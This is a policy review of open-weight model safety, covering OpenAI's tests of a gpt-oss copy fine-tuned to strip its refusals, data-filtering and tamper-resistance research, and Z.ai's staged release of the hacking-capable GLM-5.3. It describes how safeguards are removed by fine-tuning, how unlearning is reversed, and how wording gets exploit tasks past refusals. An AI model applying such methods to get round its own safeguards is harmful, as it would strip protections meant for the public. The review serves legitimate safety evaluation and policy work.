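### What the altered copies could do

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | About equal | Similar to Kimi K2 | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
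| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |
| Long questions on biological weapons | Worse | No clear difference | Above the rough expert estimate (20%) |
| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points worse | Not compared | No expert score |
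| Attacks on simulated networks | Both zero without hints | Not compared | No expert score |

Wallace and colleagues put the altered gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on laboratory know-how, while OpenAI lists o3 as the best model. The figures are not exactly comparable, because the researchers tested a nearly finished version and the model card covers the final one. A one-point difference could also easily be due to chance.

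SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Cybersecurity training did little to raise the model's scores. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained copy mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security: it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. The researchers tried several other ways to raise its scores, but none added more than four percentage points.

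An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues fitted the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts with the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*), where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* reflects how much the attempts resemble one another. If the attempts are independent, *α* is 1, and a model with a 20 per cent chance on each attempt has a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts. If the model keeps making similar mistakes and *α* is 0.5, that chance falls to 54 per cent.

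OpenAI estimated that the altered gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent on the professional challenges. A well-funded group searching published code for flaws on its own computers might manage that many, but an intruder on a live network would probably attract attention long before then.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For instance, it added training data on faulty protocols and built the test with unpublished protocols, whose answers a model could not have seen in training.

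METR made 17 of the recommendations. The review was narrow, as METR (2025) explains. OpenAI considered only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove one passage, about differences between a draft and the published study, but METR did not change its conclusions.

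METR's main unresolved concern was the meaning of "High". It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process and has internal thresholds set in advance, which it did not disclose. This matters because o3, the model used for comparison, was itself close to High. METR notes that o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the one on published protocols. It also fell short on the new test with unpublished protocols. The finding that gpt-oss was below High therefore rests heavily on its difficulty finding mistakes in laboratory work. That is a sensible thing to care about, since a novice without help will make many such mistakes, but outsiders cannot check how much a model would have to improve before OpenAI changed its verdict.

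### The argument for release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to publish. They don't set out the reasoning as a formal argument, but it amounts to something like this:

1. OpenAI's testers drew out about as much dangerous ability as a realistic attacker could.
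2. The resulting models were still below High in biology and cybersecurity.
3. In biology, the release would add little to what existing open models could do.
4. A model that meets these conditions is safe enough to publish, given its benefits.

Publishing the weights had benefits. In its released form, gpt-oss-120b came close to o3 on a test of realistic health conversations, and a clinic can run it on its own hardware.

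The third premise, that the model is only slightly better than its rivals, matters less if the second is right and the model is below the level at which it helps novices make weapons. If the second is wrong, the third is the only remaining reason to expect little extra harm.

Attackers may do better than OpenAI's testers, though few criminal groups could match the company's staff and methods. Most of the model's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving it web access, and more elaborate methods added little. This suggests that the testers were near the limit of what anyone could achieve with this kind of training in mid-2025.

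But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that they gave the model only simple tools, and that an attacker could train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also had limited time, while attackers can keep the weights for years. METR gives an example outside the scope of its review, in which a biology start-up does major retraining for legitimate reasons and publishes the result, and others build on it. So the first premise is fairly strong for a criminal group working alone in 2025 and weaker for a government or a chain of well-funded companies.

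**Tools improve after release.** The cybersecurity copy failed largely because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily. Better software around a model can partly make up for such weaknesses without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues cite work in which more structured software that tracks progress and delegates subtasks improved results. A failed attack on a simulated network in August 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what the same weights could do in 2027.

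The models people can download have improved even faster. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the fixes. This shows how quickly a verdict about "existing open models" goes out of date, though it is not evidence that gpt-oss became more dangerous.

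Tse and colleagues warn that comparing a model with the baseline on the day of release does not show how much harm it could cause later. They propose defining in advance what should trigger a new evaluation. After a model's weights are public, the developer can still use a new evaluation to warn defenders and inform its next release.

Small increases in risk can add up when each new model is compared with those already public. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while it was still testing, and their results strengthened the case that gpt-oss would add little risk. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen because two other companies had released their models first, even though gpt-oss itself had not changed.

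Suppose the best open model scores 45 on a test of dangerous biology, and experts would call a score of 60 High. Suppose also that every developer publishes a new model only if it beats the best open model by no more than four points.

| Release | Score | Gain over the last release | Gain over the original 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 52 | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 55 | 3 | 10 |
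| Fourth | 59 | 4 | 14 |
| Fifth | 62 | 3 | 17 |

All five releases follow the rule, yet the fifth is High. Wallace and colleagues warn of this outcome and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. An absolute limit of 60 would stop the fifth release. With a fixed baseline, where developers had to stay within four points of the original 45, the second release would already need a special justification. Measurement error makes both rules harder to apply. The uncertainty on some of OpenAI's tests was several points wide, so the tests can miss a real increase of four points, and a model that scores 59 may really be at 60 or above.

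An absolute limit also works only if every developer follows it, which is a reason to put it in law rather than leave it to each company.

A proposal by Tse and colleagues also uses a relative measure, matching the intensity of testing to a model's distance from the best closed models. Open models that exceed the closed ones would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well below would need only lighter measures. This saves small developers a lot of work. But if the best closed models are very dangerous, a model can be well below them and still above the level at which it helps novices. OpenAI cautiously judged that ChatGPT Agent had reached that level by July 2025. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models lag behind closed ones by six to 12 months, which would have put an open model at the same level between January and July 2026.

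OpenAI's comparison with other open models has two further weaknesses. First, OpenAI did not retrain the other three models, so it underestimated what attackers could already do with them and probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add. This makes the assessment of gpt-oss more cautious, but the worst case for the other models remains unknown. Second, the comparison covered only biology. For cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model whose service it could monitor and shut down.

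### Defining the attacker before testing

How risky a model appears depends on who testers assume will use it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes that developers describe the attacker before they begin testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The description would cover the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. Writing it down first makes it harder for developers to look at the results and then choose an attacker whom the model doesn't help.

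OpenAI described its attacker, and added detail after the reviewers asked for it, but the description still falls short on two of Zhang's attributes. It sets no time limit, and it combines two people. The attacker who retrains the model is an expert with a million dollars, while the biology threshold concerns a novice. Combining them makes sense if the expert publishes the altered model and the novice downloads it, but then the novice also benefits from whatever other people add later. Separate profiles for the expert and the novice would make this clear.

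Profiles also make claims about different models easier to compare. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's finding was about novices, so a developer could report both findings about the same model. Profiles do not solve the underlying problem that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons, also in February 2026. Nobody has yet shown that Zhang's scheme leads to better predictions, but for now it is useful because it exposes assumptions that readers can dispute.

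### Few developers have followed

OpenAI's study differed from what other open-weight developers had disclosed by mid-2025. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta said it had tested for chemical, biological and nuclear risks but did not report its methods or results. Alibaba had published a brief safety evaluation of Qwen 2.5, apparently without trying to remove the safeguards, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1.

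Researchers have since largely agreed that any worst-case assessment of an open model must include malicious fine-tuning, a position set out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Developers' practice has changed much less. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) sets four criteria for evaluations that fit the particular risks of open weights, and reviews 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

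Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Stephen Casper worked on both reviews, so they are not independent. Developers may also run tests that they never publish. Some later releases came with older kinds of safety figures, such as Mistral's refusal rate for Large 4.

Cost explains part of this, since a smaller company may not be able to spend a million dollars attacking its own model. Shared methods reduce the cost. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tampering tests. It checks whether the altered model is still useful as well as whether it complies with harmful requests, because an incoherent model is little help to an attacker even if it answers everything.

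Outsiders can run such tests too, but usually only after the release, when the result can no longer affect the decision to publish.

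## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data: the Deep Ignorance experiment

If the retrained copy of gpt-oss in OpenAI's tests had given novices serious help with a weapon, OpenAI could have kept the weights private or tried to build a model that would give little such help even after a stranger retrained it. Some laws and codes depend on the second option being possible. The EU's Code of Practice calls for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning, and SB 1047 would have required reasonable care in adding safeguards. If no method works, such a duty either achieves nothing or becomes a ban on publishing weights.

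### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens of text. The developer then trains it on far fewer examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This later training mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a little fine-tuning can make the model use it again.

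A chemist who has promised never to discuss nerve agents won't explain how to make one, and neither will a person who never studied chemistry. Someone might persuade the chemist in an evening, but the other person would first need years of study and the right books.

Unlearning, too, has so far mostly hidden knowledge instead of removing it. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

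### Tamper-resistant training and its re-evaluation

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make unlearning last. They suppressed an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's knowledge of one hazardous field, such as biological weapons, then trained the model against simulated attackers. In each round, an attacker fine-tuned a copy of the model, and the training program measured how much of the knowledge had come back and adjusted the original weights so that the next attack would recover less. Part of each adjustment was meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

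The paper originally claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, tested with 28 simulated adversaries. A later version claims resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps, tested with 26. In the later version, the undefended model answered 70.5 per cent of the biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The defended model scored 28.1 per cent before the attacks and an average of 35.2 per cent after them. The defence also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent.

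An average across attacks can hide a failure, because an attacker needs only one method that works. If 24 of 26 attacks leave a model scoring 25 per cent and the other two restore it to 70, the average is 28.5, which looks like a success.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks on the published model, five times each. The original paper had reported that two of the three failed completely, but in the repeats the best run of each attack scored above 60 per cent, close to the undefended model's score. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, an early version of the defended model also revealed much of the supposedly lost knowledge without any retraining.

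The defence had side effects that did not show up in the first tests. The model's score on school-level maths problems fell from 74 to 5 per cent, and it often produced gibberish in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied with other kinds of harmful requests more often than the undefended model did. A second defence, by Rosati and colleagues, failed under repeated attacks in much the same way.

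Qi and colleagues credit both teams with early progress and accept that such methods may still make some attacks harder, but they object to broad claims. They suggest the ratings for household safes as a better model. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer knows what the test covered.

### How the filter worked

Developers can avoid the problem of removing knowledge if the model never acquires it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training language models from scratch with and without text about dangerous biology. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the University of Oxford. Their filter worked in four steps:

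1. A language model read 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons and drew up a list of key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training set.
3. A small classifier, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each was to be hazardous.
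4. The program discarded documents that scored above a set threshold.

A quick word search handled most documents, so the classifier used only about 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model did. All the filtering took a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed a final stage with more high-quality and specialised text. The control model had the same architecture and trained on the same number of tokens, but its data was unfiltered. Filtering left fewer documents, so the filtered models trained on some of them twice.

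The strongest filter did not use the classifier. It removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in the final stage. These could easily include a history of vaccination. For a second model, the researchers used the classifier in the final stage only, which reduced the share of documents removed there from 9 to 5 per cent. They therefore tested the more careful filter on only a small part of the training data.

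### What the filtered models could do

The main test, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model that knows no biology can score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer, and the unfiltered model had only recently passed 50 per cent when the researchers stopped training. They therefore dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model could not compare the options.

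"Deep Ignorance" compared filtering training data with circuit breaking, one of the strongest earlier defences. Circuit breaking retrains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up.

| Test | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without visible options | No better than chance | Slightly better than the filtered model |
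| Multiple-choice questions | Worse than the unfiltered control | Slightly worse still |
| Further training on hazardous biology | Resisted 10,000 steps | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
| Further training on encyclopaedia articles | No knowledge regained | Defence quickly stopped working |
| A passage containing the answer | Answered well | Struggled to use the passage |
| Further training and a passage | Defence failed | Defence failed |

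Deep Ignorance found no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology. The result for encyclopaedia articles matters to ordinary businesses because a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents can unintentionally destroy a circuit-breaking defence. Models protected by filtering alone avoid this risk because they have no circuit-breaking defence to lose. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did best overall, but they also failed the last test.

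O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology, as well as withholding the hazardous material. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous documents to include errors and mixed these versions into the training data. This often made their filtered models better at the test questions, perhaps because the false documents still taught the models what such questions and answers tend to look like.

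### How much resistance is 10,000 steps?

The longest attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of what the model had trained on. It took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount of training and that a few thousand more steps would add little to the cost.

"Deep Ignorance" predicts that an attacker's main difficulty will be getting good training data. The test questions and the document collection used in the attacks cost more than $200,000 to create, and that collection covers only harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. The argument is strong when applied to a lone attacker, who may not be able to tell a useful paper from a useless one, but weaker for a government laboratory or a biotechnology company.

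Information that the user supplies is a more serious problem. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models used the passages as well as the unfiltered ones did. A model connected to a search engine can look up such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search, so a model that only repeats what it finds adds little. This is fair for a single fact in a single paper, but a strong model can also compare twenty papers, identify two that conflict and explain which one applies. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, web access accounted for a good part of the biology gains.

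The models were small and weak for their size, with about a seventeenth as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b and no training as chatbots or agents. All the questions tested knowledge, not the ability to plan an experiment or find the mistake in one. The team also designed the attacks on its own defence, so the results show only that these attacks failed. It published the models so that others can attack them too.

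### Newer methods

The original filter removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, so a useful article could stay in the training set without its hazardous sentences. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did and did less damage to other abilities. For their largest models, an unfiltered model needed only roughly 1/7,000 of the compute to do as well in medicine as a token-filtered one.

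Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical text, taking out the most medical fifth of the training data, but they used some of the removed documents during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model up to the unfiltered model's level.

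In the largest model tested, with about one billion parameters, filtering alone required 100,000 tokens, unlearning after pretraining 150,000, token filtering 230,000, and the new method 2.09 million. The new method's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from three times as many tokens in the smallest model to about twenty times as many in the largest.

The 100,000 tokens are about one novel's worth of text. The 2.09 million are about twenty times as many, but still only about 0.01 per cent of what the model trained on. These results are hard to compare with the apparently much better figure of 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, while O'Brien's team asked factual questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts. When the attack on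 the two largest models went on for longer, the new method's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a single model with a small, removable module for each sensitive field beside the network's main layers. Training on virology papers always changed the virology module but only sometimes changed the main layers. Training on general text always changed the main layers and mostly left out the sensitive modules. Deleting the virology module afterwards removed most of what the model had learned from the virology papers.

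A developer could use this to publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to approved laboratories through a monitored service. The developer would have to delete the module from the published files, because anyone could reactivate a module that was only switched off. With four modules, one training run produced five versions of the model (the core alone, or the core plus one of the modules). Filtering would need five runs to produce them. The method also worked much better than filtering when many documents had no labels, as is likely with text from the web. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a related method that confines biology knowledge from Wikipedia to a removable set of weights.

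Roland and colleagues tested their method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models with up to five billion parameters. After deletion, restoring the lost ability through retraining was about as hard as teaching it to a model trained on filtered data. But the attackers in this test had only about 500,000 tokens of training data, and the researchers expect that more data or computing would recover some of the ability.

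Rathi and Radford's results and those on modules both suggest that removing data has a stronger effect in larger models. That is encouraging, but the effect is partly due to large unfiltered models learning much more from the same papers than small ones do. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models can widen even while the filtered model gets better at the dangerous subject, and a regulator should care mostly about how good the filtered model is.

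### Why results differ by field

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems for open-weight models, in five groups: training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring after release. The first problem is why filtering works for some kinds of harm and not others.

Filtering training data has worked poorly against toxic language. Maini and colleagues, and separately Li and colleagues, found that models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that toxicity differs from dangerous knowledge in how much a model has to know. A model needs no special facts to write a rude reply and can learn rudeness almost anywhere, but the details of a virus's genetics come from a small number of documents, and a model that never reads them cannot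 easily guess their contents.

On this view, specialised biology is a good case for filtering, and some developers of biological models already filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include humans, other animals and plants) out of its training data, and that ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. It says it is an open question how well this protection survives tampering.

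Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering is more durable when it covers a whole scientific or engineering field than when it covers a niche within one. A model trained on the rest of a field can infer part of what was removed, so removing a few dozen dangerous virology papers may not be enough. An effective filter may also have to remove a lot of legitimate science.

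According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace's team at OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Nobody outside the company can say with confidence why, since developers rarely disclose how much data they removed. The filter may have been too narrow, or a large reasoning model may have worked out much of what it had not read. Larger models also learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filters. This is a single case, but gpt-oss is far more capable than any model in the successful experiments.

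Cybersecurity knowledge is even harder to remove, because finding a flaw in a program mostly means reading code carefully, which programmers do every day to fix their own software. When GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, it used skills that a maintainer needs to check whether a fix is complete. A developer could remove papers about hacking, and Roland and colleagues isolated a set of cybersecurity papers in its own module, but their model's main layers still trained on a large collection of ordinary code. Bengio and colleagues add that few developers would give up coding ability because it is very valuable commercially.

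Roland's experiment with children's stories shows how overlap between topics weakens this kind of removal. The team put four of 48 story topics in separate modules. After the module for one of these topics was deleted, the model still wrote about that topic as well as an ordinary model does after 61 per cent of its training. Full filtering removed slightly less of the ability, leaving the model at 65 per cent. The model had learned most of what it needed from the other stories.

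### What a regulator could require

The first requirement is that a developer filter the data before pretraining begins, whereas it can add refusals in the last weeks before a release. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. EU officials could therefore ask for a filtering plan when a developer notifies them of a model under Article 52, ideally before training starts.

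They could also ask for a small-scale trial. Training two models of the size used in Deep Ignorance, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, takes about 4.6 × 10^22 operations in total, less than a thousandth of the 6 × 10^25 that the company in Lyon plans to use. Judging by gpt-oss, a trial would not prove that the filter works in the large model, but it would reveal a filter that does not work at all.

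Disclosing how they filter training data would take developers little extra work. By mid-2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists questions that developers could answer when they publish weights. A regulator could require answers and keep the sensitive parts confidential.

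The same document lists curating training data and auditing models with full access among the most important techniques. The institute's staff helped run Deep Ignorance, so its opinion of filtering is not independent, but its case for audits does not depend on that experiment.

A developer who claims that a safeguard is durable should state how much further training the model withstood, on what data, and with what tools, much as safes are rated by the attacks they withstand. The developer should also report the worst result of repeated attacks instead of the average, measure the damage to ordinary abilities, and test the altered model with access to documents and web search. Someone other than the safeguard's inventors should then try to break it. A law could require all this today, but it could not sensibly require that a safeguard be impossible to remove, because no known method comes close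 to achieving that.

It seems reasonable for the law to require developers of models with systemic risk to filter specialised weapons-related biology out of training data or explain why they haven't. Filtering takes little computing power and hasn't measurably harmed performance in other subjects. Requiring it in every case would be premature while the successful experiments involve small models and proxy tests. It would also prevent developers from using a better method instead if they found one, and those who build models for virologists would need another way to control access.

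Filtering also produces a sorted collection of the most hazardous documents in the training data, which an attacker who wants to retrain the model would otherwise lack. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs, although it covered only proxy subjects. The duty to protect a model against theft should also cover this collection, even after the weights become public.

Even after doing all of this, a developer should keep the weights private if a retrained copy of the model with web search still gives serious help with a weapon. For cyberattacks, no filter yet separates the dangerous skill from the useful one, so a regulator has to rely mainly on decisions about whether, when and in what stages the developer releases the model.

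## Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company planned to keep the weights private for about two more weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June Z.ai had published the weights of an earlier model, GLM-5.2, and two government institutes had since measured how well it could hack. Their results show how much time defenders have between when an ability appears in a closed model and when it appears in one that anyone can download.

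### How far behind GLM-5.2 was

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The easiest tasks suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest usually require someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

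AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps across about 20 machines. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model tried this ten times. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the results with those of older closed models from Anthropic:

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Opus 4.6, four months older | Level with Opus 4.5, five months older |
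| Simulated attack | Level with Opus 4.5, almost seven months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |
| Cost of one simulated attack | $46 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6: $85) | $1.19 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6: $85) |
| Cost per task, where both models always succeeded | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

AISI estimates that recent open models lag by four to seven months. In its internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

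AISI has less confidence in the simulated attack than in the short tasks, partly because it has only a few such simulations. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it could not break into the next machine or because it could not sustain such a long plan. A real attack would be harder, since the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. However, AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, which an attacker with months to spare could do.

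The difference in cost may matter as much as the lag. At advertised prices, the $85 that pays for one attempt by Opus 4.6 would pay for about 70 by DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cost of running the models elsewhere may differ. Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually fails, but nobody sees the failures on a private machine.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, and its overall abilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old.

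The lag also varies by hacking skill. Evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). It was much weaker at exploiting vulnerabilities. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent and the closed GPT-5.5 at 41 per cent.

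For these comparisons, CAISI used versions of the leading closed models without the outer safeguards, such as filters, that the public versions have. For an attacker who can't get past those safeguards, a downloadable model that is several months behind may already be the best hacking tool available.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. CAISI sent it 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly available prompts designed to get round refusals. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without a stated malicious purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor described this difficulty, which arises because a security tester and a criminal can send the same request. CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed, so its results show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts.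 AISI found that refusals hardly hindered its testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

### What defenders can do with the lag

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before the same ability becomes available without safeguards. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would reach the same level between August and November. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat these jumps.

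In August, GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview on at least one test. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. The figures come from different set-ups, and Z.ai tested its own model. But Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 was only three points higher than CAISI's, which suggests that most of the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is real.

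Preparation time does little for people who cannot get the closed models. Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted organisations, so volunteers maintaining a small open-source library may have spent those months without it. Organisations with access still have to use the time to prepare. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

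### From security partners to public weights

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains came from further training. Z.ai trained it to find vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. Its ability to exploit them then grew more than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

On Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5 against 83.8 per cent) but clearly worse at exploiting them (54.4 against 78.0 per cent). Baptista and Chen noted in their Reuters report on the launch that nobody had independently verified the results.

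The improvement also makes the release of GLM-5.2 look riskier in hindsight. In two months, without a new base model, Z.ai raised the score on ExploitBench from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. Another well-funded group could in principle have done something similar with the public weights of GLM-5.2. It would have needed Z.ai's skill and a large collection of training environments, which were probably beyond a criminal gang but not a government. Extra cybersecurity training added almost nothing in OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, but that result evidently does not apply to every model.

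Z.ai planned to widen access in stages. Selected security partners would first examine the model in controlled settings, and other users would then get access through Z.ai's service. Z.ai would release the weights about two weeks after the announcement, once it had finished its safety assessments and strengthened its safeguards. It reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme. The weights were on Hugging Face by early September.

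Defenders got some benefit from the model before its weights came out. Working with security teams in China, Z.ai reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including some in the Linux kernel. At the time of the announcement, only 53 of these were public and 2,383 were still under embargo, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Maintainers would have had to fix 170 flaws a day to clear the backlog before the weights were released. They may have quietly fixed some, but anyone who downloaded the model could use it to look for the rest, since it had already found them once.

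It is harder to tell what the stages changed in the model itself. The model card on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, lists benchmark scores but no results from the safety assessments. It gives the same ExploitBench score that Z.ai announced in August. Unless Z.ai reused the old figure for a changed model, the published weights keep the model's full ability to build exploits, and the trusted access programme restricts only people who use Z.ai's own service.

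Baptista and Chen list three safeguards that Z.ai added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy, where anyone can undo it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Hugging Face soon counted 410,074 downloads in a month, and its users had published 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

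Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. He took the delay as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. Wagner is not a neutral observer, since his employer later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, responded to the launch by warning that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He is not neutral either, since OpenAI sells a competing model.

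### A lower threshold for public weights

The framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published later that year has no numerical limits. Tse and colleagues instead ask developers to weigh four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what might cause harm, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with as much money and expertise as a developer.
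- **Enabling capability:** the abilities that make a particular harm possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

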